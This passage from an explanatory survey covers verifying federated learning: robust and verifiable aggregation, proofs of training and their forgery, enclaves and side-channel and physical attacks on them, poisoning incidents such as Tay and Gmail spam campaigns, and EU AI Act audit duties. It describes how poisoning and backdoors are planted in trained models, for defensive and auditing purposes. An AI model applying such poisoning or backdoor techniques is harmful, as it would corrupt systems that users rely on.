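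On one thread of an Apple M4 processor, a client needed about 1.1 seconds for an update of 1,000 numbers and 15 seconds for one of 16,000. The uploads were 166 and 660 kilobytes. In simulations with 1,000 clients, a complete aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds, about 36 of which the server spent waiting for replies. An earlier protocol with the same guarantee, ACORN-robust, needed at least 203 to 341 seconds because it takes 9 to 13 rounds. Phones can drop out in every round, so a protocol with more rounds also has to wait longer in each to keep enough of them. (Part of the comparison rests on estimates, because ACORN-robust's designers never implemented it.)

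Armadillo's guarantees assume that the server follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn what it can from the messages. The committee is also poorly suited to phones that may take part only once, because its members hold long-lived keys. An attacker who later compromised enough members could decrypt old shares that the server had kept. Even if these assumptions hold, malicious clients can send false updates within the permitted range.

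Some prototypes check more than an update's size. In ByzSFL, each client compares its update with a reference update that the server has computed from trusted data, as in FLTrust, and then proves that it calculated its own weight in the average correctly. Fan and colleagues report that ByzSFL runs about 100 times as fast as earlier systems, but it uses two servers. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) tests each update on other clients' private data, using a group of machines that compute on data none of them can read. This works only if most of the machines are honest, and some of the clients supplying the test data may be malicious.

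### Proving that the aggregator followed the published rule

A dishonest aggregator could leave out one hospital's update, replace it or apply a different rule from the one it announced. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, published a protocol in September 2026 that lets outsiders detect this. It is meant for cross-silo training and uses an aggregation rule that is relatively cheap to prove. Suppose four hospitals train a model with two weights:

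| Hospital | Update | Length | Update scaled to length 1 | Cosine similarity to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (4, 3) | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| C | (4, −3) | 5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 |
| D | (−50, 0) | 50 | (−1, 0) | −1 |

Each hospital first commits to its scaled update and the update's original length, and posts the commitments on a public board where nobody can alter or delete them. It also gives the aggregator the committed values and the random numbers used to make the commitments.

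The aggregator then adds up the scaled updates, which gives (1.6, 0), and calculates the cosine similarity between each update and this sum. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. Because of the scaling, hospital D's very long update affects the sum no more than any other update does.

With a threshold of 0.7, the aggregator accepts A, B and C and rejects D. Cosine similarity involves a division and a square root, which take a lot of computation to prove, so the proof uses two simpler tests. Both use the inner product (matching numbers multiplied together, then added up) of the update and the sum. An update passes if this inner product is not negative and its square is at least the squared threshold times the squared length of the sum. For hospital B, the inner product is 1.28 and its square is 1.64, which exceeds 0.7² × 1.6²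 = 1.25. Hospital D's inner product is −1.6, so D fails the first test, although the square, 2.56, is large enough to pass the second.

Finally, the aggregator restores the accepted updates to their original lengths and averages them, which gives (3.33, 0). The plain average of all four would have been (−10, 0). An optional version replaces the plain average of accepted updates with a weighted sum, where each weight is 1/(1 − similarity). A hospital with a similarity of 0.9 then counts twice as much as one with 0.8, which further reduces the influence of a hospital with unusual patients. (A similarity of exactly 1 needs a small correction to avoid division by zero.)

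Zero-knowledge proofs cover each of these steps. Anyone can check that the aggregator included every valid submission made before the deadline, but can't see the updates or find out which ones it rejected. Hiding the rejections makes it harder for attackers to adjust their updates until they pass, but an honest hospital also can't tell from the proofs whether the rule excludes it in every round.

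The aggregator still sees every update in plaintext. The protocol therefore protects hospitals against a dishonest calculation, but not against an aggregator that tries to reconstruct their data. Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately leave secure aggregation out of their design.

In simulations with 20 or 30 clients, 10% to 40% of them malicious, the rule lost an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with plain averaging without an attack. Median aggregation lost 2.8 points and Krum lost 4.1. An earlier rule from the same research, which is impractical to prove, lost 1.8, so choosing operations that suit the proof lowered accuracy by about 0.9 points. Some individual results were worse. Under one attack with 40% malicious clients, accuracy on an artificial dataset fell from 92% to about 80%. The experiments did not include backdoors. As described, the rule places no limit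 on an update's length, so a malicious hospital could greatly increase its influence by scaling up an update that points in roughly the right direction.

The published times for large models are estimates from a calculator. Creating the proofs would take from 108 seconds for 100 clients and 100,000 weights to 30 minutes for 1,000 clients and 1 million weights, and checking them would take between 9 seconds and 14 minutes. The estimates are rough, since in one of them ten times as many weights add only 36% to the proving time, although the designers expect the main proofs to grow in proportion to the number of weights. A working prototype, run in a virtual machine on a laptop processor, created and checked its proofs within minutes and needed hundreds of megabytes of storage.

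These proofs show that the aggregator applied its rule to the submitted updates, but they don't verify the data the hospitals trained on. They also cover only clients on the official list, so an operator who controls the list could still add fake clients.

### Proving which training run produced a model

Proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in 2021, lets a verifier check a training run by repeating parts of it. The trainer saves intermediate versions of the model and records which data it used between them. The verifier repeats the training from some of these versions and compares each result with the next saved version. It has to accept small differences because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different processors.

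Forgers can exploit this tolerance. Suppose a thief steals a model with a weight of 105 and invents a training history in which the weight went from 100 to 102 to 105. The thief can then adjust the supposed training examples until a step from 102 lands close enough to 105 to pass. Rui Zhang, Jian Liu and colleagues published such an attack in 2022. A year later, Fang, Jia and colleagues, who included several of the method's inventors, produced forgeries that took less computation and worked across different verification settings. They concluded that a provably secure version would require a better theory of how neural networks learn.

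*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced two further checks. In the first, the trainer commits in advance to the seed that determines all random choices in training, so a forger can't tailor those choices afterwards. The second uses temporary overfitting, in which a model predicts an example unusually well just after training on it, then loses that advantage. If a saved version of the model shows no such advantage on the examples it has supposedly just seen, the training record is suspect. These checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time, but they may not catch later ones.

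Undisclosed data are harder to detect if the verifier repeats only a sample of the run. For example, if a trainer slipped extra examples into 10 of a run's 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeated 20 at random, the verifier would have about an 18% chance of repeating an affected one. Repeating the training also requires access to the data. An auditor might be able to get that access inside a hospital, but collecting the text from people's phones would defeat the purpose of federated learning.

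A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids this problem. The trainer commits to the dataset and the model, then proves that the stated procedure produced the model from the dataset. *ZkAudit*, as described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), adds a second stage in which auditors can ask questions about the committed data and model. For example, if the dataset records suppliers, an auditor might ask how many examples a certain supplier provided and receive a proven answer without seeing any of them.

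According to the survey, training is much harder to prove than a single prediction because it runs for a long time, each step depends on earlier ones, it often involves randomness, and it requires orders of magnitude more computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) trains only an adapter, which makes the statement to prove about ten times smaller than in prototypes that train all the weights. Proving one step on 2,048 tokens with an adapter of rank 8 took 16.8 seconds and 23.6 gigabytes of memory. A laptop could check the step in 7.6 milliseconds, or a combined proof for 10,000 steps in 132 milliseconds. At 16.8 seconds per step, one machine would need almost two days to prove 10,000 steps. If each step uses one sequence of 2,048 tokens, they cover about 20 million tokens, far less text than the 600 million sentences used to train the 2019 keyboard model.

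For full language models, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources needed to prove training for 14 configurations from four model families, including Llama and Qwen. It measures individual operations on artificial numbers, using one sequence of 512 tokens, and adds up the results according to each model's size. These estimates help with planning but don't show that anyone has proved a complete training run at that scale. The measurements also vary widely with conditions, since other users on the same machine slowed some runs by a factor of up to 70.

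If clients could prove their local training in every round, they could no longer write false updates directly or scale them up. Attackers would have to use data poisoning, which needed far more clients than model replacement in the experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. But a hospital that labels cancerous tissue as healthy can commit to those labels, train on them correctly and produce a valid proof. A proof of adapter training also does not check the base model for backdoors.

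### Signed sensor data

Suppose a car helps to train a model that recognises road signs, and someone replaces its camera's photographs with doctored ones before training begins. The car can still prove that it trained correctly on the images it received.

A camera that signs each photograph as it takes it would make this attack harder. The sensor would hold a secret key in protected hardware, and the training proof would have to show that every image carried a valid signature, so the attacker could no longer insert images from a file. If the signature also covered the time and a serial number, the proof could rule out old photographs or repeated copies.

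The attacker could still hold a printed sign or a screen in front of the camera, and the sensor would sign the photograph of this false scene. The signature would not cover labels added later. It also would not show whether the owner had left out inconvenient photographs, unless the proof accounted for every serial number. An attacker who extracted the key from one camera could sign any data as if it came from that camera.

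Signatures also raise a privacy problem, because they can identify the device. Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest group signatures for their clients, which show that a signer belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. A variant can detect two submissions from the same member in one round without linking its submissions across rounds. Cameras could use similar signatures. For a keyboard, even a perfectly protected sensor could confirm only that someone had pressed the keys, which would not rule out workers in a content farm.

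### Which prototypes would fit on a phone?

The prototypes prove different things on different machines, so their times show only rough orders of magnitude:

| Prototype | Size | Clients | Time to prove | Time to check | Data sent or stored | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL, every weight | 262,000 weights | Cost per client | 154 s | 19 s | 51 MB | 16-processor cloud machine |
| RoFL, sampled weights | 262,000 weights | Cost per client | 9 s | 3 s | About 51 MB | 16-processor cloud machine |
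| Armadillo | 16,000 weights | 1,000, simulated | 15 s per client | About 0.015 s per client | 660 KB per client | Apple M4 |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | 1 million weights | 100 | 147 s, estimated | 86 s, estimated | Hundreds of MB in prototype tests | Cloud server |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Adapter of rank 8, 2,048 tokens | One trainer | 16.8 s per step | 0.008 s per step | 220 KB per step | 23.6 GB of memory to prove, a laptop to check |

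Armadillo is the best fit for a phone, as long as the model is small. An ordinary phone would probably take longer than the M4, but phones in Google's system train while idle and charging, so a minute of extra work would matter little. If computation and upload size grew in proportion to the model, the 2019 keyboard model would need over 20 minutes of computation and a 45-megabyte upload from each phone in each round. Armadillo would also need new security settings, because its current ones cover updates of up to about 16,000 numbers. Even a rank-8 adapter for the single matrix in the section on transfer learning has four times that many.

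RoFL's upload is a bigger obstacle than its computation. For the keyboard model, each phone would send about 270 megabytes per round, and the full training run would upload about 245 terabytes, compared with 5 terabytes for plain updates. One remedy is to train fewer parameters. Lycklama and colleagues trained their larger image classifier by adjusting 40,000 parameters instead of 273,000 weights, which cut the time per round from an estimated 2,250 seconds to 208 but lowered accuracy from 85% to 82%.

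Few phones have enough memory for the adapter proofs, but a hospital or bank could provide it. For proofs of correct aggregation, the aggregator does most of the computation, so the phones' computing power matters less. But these proofs require each client to hand over its update in plain form, which the designers of phone systems have tried to avoid. For such systems, trusted hardware is a substitute that needs less computation, if people trust its manufacturer.

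## Deployed systems, incident reports and practitioner surveys

Google, Apple and Meta have run federated training on people's phones, and Google and Meta have used trusted hardware on their servers to do it. Nearly everything outsiders know about these systems comes from the companies' engineers, who write mainly about scale and privacy. They can say less about poisoning because they designed the systems so that nobody sees individual contributions.

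### What Google, Apple and Meta disclose

By 2019, Bonawitz and colleagues had used Google's federated learning system on tens of millions of phones. The system checked that each phone and app were genuine, and it didn't log individual updates (see the first section). It logged other information about the phones, including their model, software version, memory use, errors and each step of a round. Engineers suspected the network when a phone finished training but failed to upload, and the model being trained when a phone failed as soon as training began. They also used the logs to find phones that were training when they shouldn't have been. The logs are less useful against attackers, because altered software can report a normal sequence of steps.

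*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Apple first built to adjust settings rather than train models. The server sends a phone several possible settings, such as those for adapting speech recognition to the owner's vocabulary. The phone tries them on stored recordings and reports how well each one worked, and the server uses the reports to choose the next settings. Apple later added federated training, in which phones add noise to their updates before sending them. Apple has used the system for Siri's speech recognition and the QuickType keyboard.

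Only genuine devices whose owners have opted in can take part. Apple's server strips user and device identifiers from what it logs and regularly deletes old results. The phone's privacy settings show owners what it has sent, so they have a part of the provenance record that Apple lacks, the link between the data and the phone that sent it.

Speech recordings pose another provenance problem because they don't come with correct transcripts. Users correct only the mistakes they notice, so their corrections are a skewed sample. Paulik and colleagues suggest using a slower, more accurate model to produce the reference transcripts, or relying on the recogniser's confidence in each word. A full provenance record would then have to include the version of the model that produced the labels or scores.

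Meta's PAPAYA system trained a next-word model on a population of nearly 100 million devices. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that can work without rounds. Each phone downloads the current model, trains it and sends an update when ready, and the server changes the model whenever it has collected a set number of updates. This made training about five times as fast as waiting for a whole group of phones to finish. But the updates combined into one version of the model may have started from several earlier versions, so an investigator has more to reconstruct than in a system with rounds.

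Huba and colleagues also found that slow phones tended to hold more training examples. When the server ignored the slowest phones in each round to save time, it changed whose data shaped the model, and a standard measure of prediction error rose by 53% for clients in the 99th percentile.

PAPAYA uses an enclave, or trusted execution environment, to hide individual updates. Each phone verifies the enclave's software, adds a random mask to its update and sends the result to the server. The phone sends the enclave only a 16-byte seed, from which the enclave can regenerate the mask. For example, if three phones have updates of 2, 3 and 10 and masks of 40, 71 and 25, the server receives 42, 74 and 35, which add up to 151. The enclave discloses only the sum of the masks, 136, and the server subtracts it to get 15, the sum of the updates. Anyone who obtained both the third phone's seed and its message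 to the server could subtract 25 from 35 and recover that phone's update.

Meta collects statistics in a similar way. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on nearly 100 million Android devices. Each phone checks a query's privacy settings and can refuse to answer.

### How a phone checks Google's server

With substantial effort, phone owners could inspect the software that Google's older system ran on their phones, but they couldn't verify what ran on the servers. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of PAPAYA, and note that Apple has published neither its phone code nor its server code. They work at Google, so they are partly judging competitors, but they also criticize Google's older system.

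Their alternative, confidential federated computation, uses enclaves to show a phone in advance what the server can do with its data. Google has used the design in Gboard to find new words that people are typing, as Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes. InfoQ (2025) put the coverage at more than 900 languages. Daly and colleagues extended it to model training in their 2026 paper, and it works as follows:

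1. Engineers write the training program and put it in an access policy, along with fingerprints of the software that will run it. Google signs the policy and publishes it in a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but can't alter unnoticed.
2. A key service starts in an enclave and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the service holds the private key that decrypts it.
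3. The phone downloads the policy, the public key and an attestation of the key service's software. It checks that both the software and the policy are in the log.
4. If the checks succeed, the phone encrypts its training text, ties it to the policy and uploads it.
5. The training program starts in another enclave and asks for the decryption key. The service releases it only if the program's attestation matches the policy.
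6. The program trains the model, with help from other enclaves whose software it has checked. It adds noise and releases the results that the policy allows.
7. When the key expires, the service deletes it, and nobody can decrypt the uploads any more.

The key service also limits repeated runs. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may resume only from a state saved after one of rounds 200 to 205. If it could repeat round 200, it would release a second version of the same result with fresh noise, and averaging the two would remove some of the noise that protects users.

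For one Japanese model, the system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all, whereas the older system took 38 days to reach fewer than half as many phones. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months, and its privacy budget was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use. These figures are on a different scale from ε, but smaller values again mean stronger privacy. In a live trial with 3.5 million devices in each group, users typed about as fast with the new model as with the existing one and changed its suggestions about as often. So far, the largest models trained this way have 10 million weights.

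The four systems compare as follows:

| System | Scale | Who can take part | Check before or at upload | What the operator records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | Tens of millions of phones | Idle, charging phones on an unmetered network | Server checks that the phone and app are genuine | Phone health and training steps, but no individual updates |
| Apple, 2021 | Siri speech recognition and the QuickType keyboard | The same, if the owner has opted in | Server checks that the device is genuine | Results without identifiers, deleted after a time |
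| Meta, 2021 | Nearly 100 million devices | Phones that meet conditions such as being idle | Phone verifies the enclave | Progress of each task; phones keep their own participation history |
| Google, 2026 | 17.8 million uploads for one model | Charging phones on Wi-Fi with suitable data | Phone verifies the key service and policy | Permitted programs, in a public log; which encrypted uploads each round used |

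The public log shows which programs could have read the data, but it can't be used to verify Google's figures for the number of devices or the results of the live trial. A log also protects people only if someone competent reads it. Eichner and colleagues wrote that phones could be set to require an independent auditor's signature on every policy, but that the production system did not yet require one.

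The log also may not make all data processing public. The policy can allow a secret function to process each user's data before training, as long as it handles one user at a time. The privacy guarantee still holds because the noise limits each user's influence whatever the function does. But the function could drop or rewrite text, and an auditor could not tell how from the public programs.

### Phones can check the server, but not the reverse

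These checks protect users from the operator much more than they protect the model from users, because false and genuine text look the same once encrypted, and by design Google's staff can't read either. Daly and colleagues describe how the system limits each phone's effect on the model to protect privacy, but they don't describe a test for poisoned text.

With training moved to the server, phones no longer send updates, so an attacker can't write an update directly or scale it up, as in model replacement. The enclave now does the clipping, which altered phone software could skip in the older system. An attacker can still upload invented text without having to type it.

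Each upload also has few chances to influence the model. The training run for the Japanese model used 6,500 uploads in each of 3,000 rounds, or 19.5 million in total, from a pool of 17.8 million, so it used most uploads once and the rest twice. A phone that is always charging therefore no longer contributes to more rounds of a run by being available at unpopular hours, but it could still gain influence by uploading more than once. In the design by Eichner and colleagues, each phone limits its own repeat contributions by checking a local log. Altered software could ignore that limit unless the server had another way to enforce it.

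In principle, the training program could check for poisoned text, because it processes the text unencrypted. But attackers can study the filter if it is part of the public program. If the filter is in the secret function, it can examine only one user's text at a time, so it can't detect that a thousand phones have submitted the same strange sentence.

The new system also improves part of the provenance record by letting the operator see which encrypted uploads went into each round, though not what they contain. An investigator could therefore link a faulty model version to a list of uploads, but nobody could open them once the key had expired.

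### Side channels

An enclave hides the data inside it, but someone who controls the surrounding machines can watch how the enclave behaves. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, March 2026) describes six such side channels in Google's platform. The study covers only programs that count or add up values by category.

One attack uses the length of an encrypted message, which an insider can see without decrypting it. For example, an insider may want to know whether a target uses Reddit on an iPhone or an Android phone. The insider first submits data from fake users who all have Android phones, so that the enclave's table already has a row for Reddit on Android. The message to the next enclave is then 190 bytes long if the target's data falls in that row, but 217 bytes if the target has an iPhone, because the table needs a new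 row.

The defence is to add a random amount of padding:

padded length = the larger of L and L + τ + noise

L is the true length of the message, and τ is a fixed addition, large enough that the noise rarely cancels it. The noise varies enough that a difference of 27 bytes reveals little. Bell-Clark and colleagues have added this defence to their published code.

A second attack relies on observing memory use. A program's table grows in jumps, so an insider can fill it with fake entries until one more new category would trigger the next jump, then watch for that jump. The proposed defence slightly randomises the size at which the table grows.

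They leave the other four side channels to future research: the timing of messages, the memory locations where a program reads or writes data, the locations from which it fetches instructions, and changes in its encrypted memory. Anyone who can monitor the network can observe the timing and length of messages. Observing the other three side channels currently requires full control of the host machine.

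Both attacks described in detail depend on fake users. The design is meant to protect everyone else's privacy even when such users are present, but it includes no similar guarantee about the model's accuracy.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

In 2025, several academic teams published attacks that require physical access to a server. The teams placed a small circuit board between the processor and its memory, where it could observe or redirect encrypted data. Some of these attacks work because server processors encrypt the same value at the same address the same way each time, which makes repeated values recognisable.

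Researchers at KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham built such a board for about $50 and used it in an attack called Battering RAM. A group including researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published the TEE.fail attack in October 2025, using equipment costing less than $1,000. TEE.fail worked on servers with current DDR5 memory and affected both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the two technologies Google's new system relies on.

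TEE.fail could also extract the keys used to sign attestations, which would let an attacker make an ordinary program appear to be running in a genuine enclave. In a system like Google's, a key service could then accept the false attestation and release the keys that decrypt users' text.

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from the threats their products are meant to withstand. Eichner and colleagues also exclude them, saying they require "a very high degree of sophistication" and have no known mitigation. The 2025 attacks weaken the first reason. They do not show that anyone has attacked Google's servers, and an outsider would first have to get into a guarded data centre. But the system is also meant to protect users from a dishonest operator, who would already have access to the machines.

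A second layer of encryption can reduce the damage if an enclave fails. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes adding a form of secure aggregation that needs only one message from each phone. This works for tasks such as counting words, where the server needs only a total, but it wouldn't directly suit the new training system, in which the enclave has to read each phone's text. The zero-knowledge proofs in the previous section don't require any trust in hardware, but they need far more computation.

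### What device attestation can show

Attestation can also work in the opposite direction, with a server checking a device. On a typical Android phone, protected hardware uses a key that the manufacturer installed to sign a statement about the phone and the system software it booted. A further check can identify the app. The server can then reject emulators and phones that openly run modified software.

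The check depends on the keys staying secret. Some have leaked from manufacturers, and people have used them to pass off modified phones as unmodified ones. Google publishes a list of revoked keys, but it can revoke a key only after learning of the leak. The check also covers the software only at start-up, so it can't rule out that malware has since taken over the running app.

Attestation would be stronger if devices trained inside their own enclaves, so that the server could check the training code. Intel designed its OpenFL system to do this at participating organisations, partly to prevent model poisoning. It is harder on phones because, as Eichner and colleagues explain, suitable enclaves are not widely available and the training code has to go into apps that other companies build and may keep secret. A 2024 review by Daly and colleagues lists mutual verification between phones and servers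 as a goal for future systems.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) points out that moving models and data onto a customer's hardware changes who has to verify the software before giving it anything sensitive.

Even a perfect attestation covers only the device and its software. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 second-hand smartphones through Berlin. By his account, Google Maps showed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street. The phones didn't need altered software, because their location sensors correctly reported that they were moving slowly. Google Maps wrongly inferred that each phone was in a car. It is not a federated learning system, but a model trained on those readings would have learned the same mistake.

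### Tay and the spam filters

The best-known case of users corrupting a system that learned from them is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability, which its apology did not identify. Tay would repeat whatever users told it to, which accounted for some of the worst posts, so it is unclear how much of its behaviour came from learning.

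Spam filters provide clearer evidence of deliberate poisoning. They learn partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam, and spammers can mark messages too. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, reported in 2018 that Gmail had faced at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers had marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to mislead the filter. His account shows that people try this against a live service, but not how much spam got through as a result.

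In a 2008 experiment, Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a widely used open-source spam filter, practically useless when it was unprotected. The attacker sent spam full of ordinary words, so the filter learned to treat normal messages as spam.

These attacks are much like the rating attacks by Hillel and colleagues described earlier. In each case, the attackers used the feedback channel the service offered to everyone.

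### Why an absence of reports is weak evidence

The attacks on Tay and Gmail targeted centralised services, where an attack is far easier to notice than in a federated system. Anyone could read Tay's posts. Google could see millions of "not spam" reports arriving at once, look up the accounts that sent them and read the messages. In a federated spam filter, the reports would stay on the phones and secure aggregation would hide each phone's update from the server.

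The effect of the attack might also go unnoticed. A backdoored keyboard shows the attacker's word only to people who type the trigger. They may find the suggestion odd and delete it, but are unlikely to report it as a security incident. Even if someone did report it, engineers would have to work out whether the cause was an attacker, a popular joke or the web text used for pretraining. The operator would then have to decide whether to publish the finding.

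An absence of public reports about poisoned federated systems would therefore prove little. To take invented figures, suppose an analyst starts with a 20% estimate that someone has successfully poisoned a certain system. If an attack would have led to a public report 90% of the time, the absence of a report should lower the estimate to about 2%. If it would have led to one only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 19%. The lack of reports doesn't suggest that attacks are common, either.

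### What practitioners report

Surveys can reach organisations that would never publish an incident, but they depend on what respondents know. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations. Respondents named poisoning more often than any other attack as the greatest threat to their business. The researchers suggested that the Tay chatbot might be one reason. Twenty-five of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

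A much larger survey in 2025 suggests that poisoning is common. IO, a company that sells compliance software, questioned about 3,000 security managers in Britain and the United States, and 26% said their organisation had suffered a data-poisoning attack in the previous year. This figure is hard to interpret because respondents didn't have to provide evidence, and some may have counted any bad data or suspicious input as poisoning. Others may have suffered an attack without noticing, particularly if they lacked tools, as most of the earlier sample did. The survey covered AI and information security in general, so it can't be used to estimate how often federated systems are attacked.

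In a study published in 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 industrial practitioners and found that prior knowledge of machine-learning security influenced how they perceived threats. Reported concern about poisoning could therefore rise because more people have heard of it, even if attacks have not become more frequent.

Surveys of federated learning are smaller and cover different problems. The 2025 interview study of cross-silo practitioners mentioned in the first section found obstacles ranging from doubts about the model's performance to a lack of incentives and trust between organisations. A hospital that hasn't joined a federated project because it distrusts its partners can't report how often they send poisoned updates.

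Researchers can sometimes check provenance records directly instead of asking people about them. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that licence information on popular hosting sites was missing more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. The auditors could look up the sources of these datasets because they were public, which is not possible for text on other people's phones.

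## What an audit of the whole training loop would require

Regulators increasingly expect developers to be able to show where their training data came from. Some of their rules work for federated learning, but others assume the developer has the data and can hand it to an inspector.

### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act places its main data duties on developers of high-risk systems. A keyboard would not normally count as high-risk, but a hospital's diagnostic model probably would. These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028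 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's edition of *Article 10* requires developers to have suitable data governance practices, covering the origin of the data, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, and later steps such as labelling and cleaning. Developers must also look for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The datasets must be representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. The operator of a federated keyboard can describe how its app collects text but can't check any of that text for errors.

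*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs throughout their lifetimes, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. It doesn't mention training records. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what to log, and suggests giving every dataset and training run a unique identifier so that an engineer can trace a model back to its data.

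*Article 15* covers feedback loops and poisoning. Developers of a system that keeps learning after release must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. The wording doesn't make clear whether this covers a keyboard that stays fixed between releases. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use.

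The same article requires measures against data poisoning and model poisoning "where appropriate", but it uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pretrained components. A false update from a client doesn't fit neatly under either term, though the article's general duty to resist outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses would probably still cover it.

Article 74 requires developers to give the authorities full access to training, validation and testing datasets where the authorities need it for their work, remotely if appropriate. A developer that never receives the data can't provide this access by itself. Recital 69, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, accepts training methods that bring the algorithm to the data as long as developers still meet the data governance requirements, but it doesn't explain how they could do both.

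Security agencies have given similar advice. On 22 May 2025, the US National Security Agency published guidance on AI data security with other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, as reported in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The guidance is not binding. The summary in Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* (2025) lists ten recommendations, the first being to use data from authoritative sources and keep a cryptographically signed database of the data's provenance. The agencies also suggest federated learning to protect privacy, although it prevents the operator from keeping such a database for individual examples.

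The Australian Cyber Security Centre refers readers to an attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST counts malicious client updates as model poisoning, so its usage is closer than the Act's to that of the research literature. The taxonomy helps an auditor list the attacks to consider, but it isn't a procedure for checking whether one has happened.

*Designing and Developing AI Technologies* explains that data protection law also applies, in principle, to any processing of personal data during training. The UK Information Commissioner's Office warns in its guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies that the information clients share in federated learning may indirectly expose their personal data. An operator that stores client updates for an audit therefore has to protect them and justify keeping them.

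Articles 10 and 74 and the agencies' provenance database work best when someone can inspect the data. An operator could meet much of what Articles 12 and 15 require with logs, tests and safeguards, without seeing any user's text.

### The audit, stage by stage

The table below lists what an auditor would need at each stage of the loop. It adds the base model to the stages in the first section because the model can have faults before any phone takes part in training.

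| Stage | Claim to check | Record needed | Who holds it | How to verify it | What stays unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The publisher trained it on the stated data | Signed fingerprint, list of datasets, run identifier | Publisher | Check the signature; repeat the training or check a proof | Whether the data contain poison that nobody recognises |
| Enrolment | Clients are genuine devices whose owners agreed | Attestation result, consent setting, eligibility rules | Operator and device | Check attestations; inspect random devices | Whether one person controls many genuine devices |
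| Data capture | The app collected this batch during real use | Commitment to the batch, with dates and app version | Device | Open the commitment; inspect the device | Whether someone staged the behaviour |
| Local training | The client followed the plan on that batch | Plan, starting model, batch commitment | Device | Proof of training, or an attested enclave | Whether the examples were honest |
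| Upload | Each update arrived unaltered and counted once | Commitment to the update, single-use ticket | Device and aggregator | Compare the two sides' receipts | Who sent it, if tickets are anonymous |
| Aggregation | The operator applied the published rule to every valid update | Rule version, commitments, dropouts, result | Aggregator | Proof of aggregation | Which client caused a change, under secure aggregation |
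| Testing | This version passed these tests | Model fingerprint, test set, scores, pass marks | Operator | Run the tests again | Behaviour that no test triggers |
| Release | Users received the version that passed | Signed manifest naming the rounds, base model and tests | Operator and device | Compare fingerprints | What the model does after each phone adapts it |
| Changed behaviour | The release changed what users did by a stated amount | Release dates, trial groups, group totals | Operator | Compare with users who kept an older model | The effect on any one person |
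| New data | Each example carries the release that influenced it | Release number, suggestions shown, typed or tapped | Device | Inspect random devices | Influence that users carry over from earlier suggestions |

Some checks need far more computing resources than others. Comparing two fingerprints takes a fraction of a second, while the training proofs described earlier need more memory than a phone has. An auditor can check the operator's records without anyone's private data, but needs the cooperation of the devices' owners to check the devices' records.

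Two of these records join the stages into a loop. The release manifest links a model to what produced it. It might record that release 13 came from round 3,000 of run 58, that the run started from base model B7 and used text written under release 12, and that release 13 passed version 9 of the test set.

The other record links each batch of data to the model that shaped it. With each example, the app would store the release number, the suggestions it displayed, and whether the user typed or tapped the word. If a phone received a new release while collecting a batch, it would put the examples from before and after the update into separate batches. Phones could report the number of examples per release through secure aggregation. The operator might then learn that 70% of the examples in a run came from release 12 and 30% from release 11, without learning the split for any individual phone.

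With both records, an auditor can trace release 13 back to text written under release 12, then to the run that produced release 12, and so on. Without release numbers on the examples, the auditor would have to guess each example's release from its date, and would guess wrong for phones that updated late.

### Tracing a planted phrase

Suppose users of release 13 complain that the keyboard suggests "at Joe's Diner" after "see you". The operator has kept the manifests and the saved versions of the model, and has labelled the examples on the phones with release numbers.

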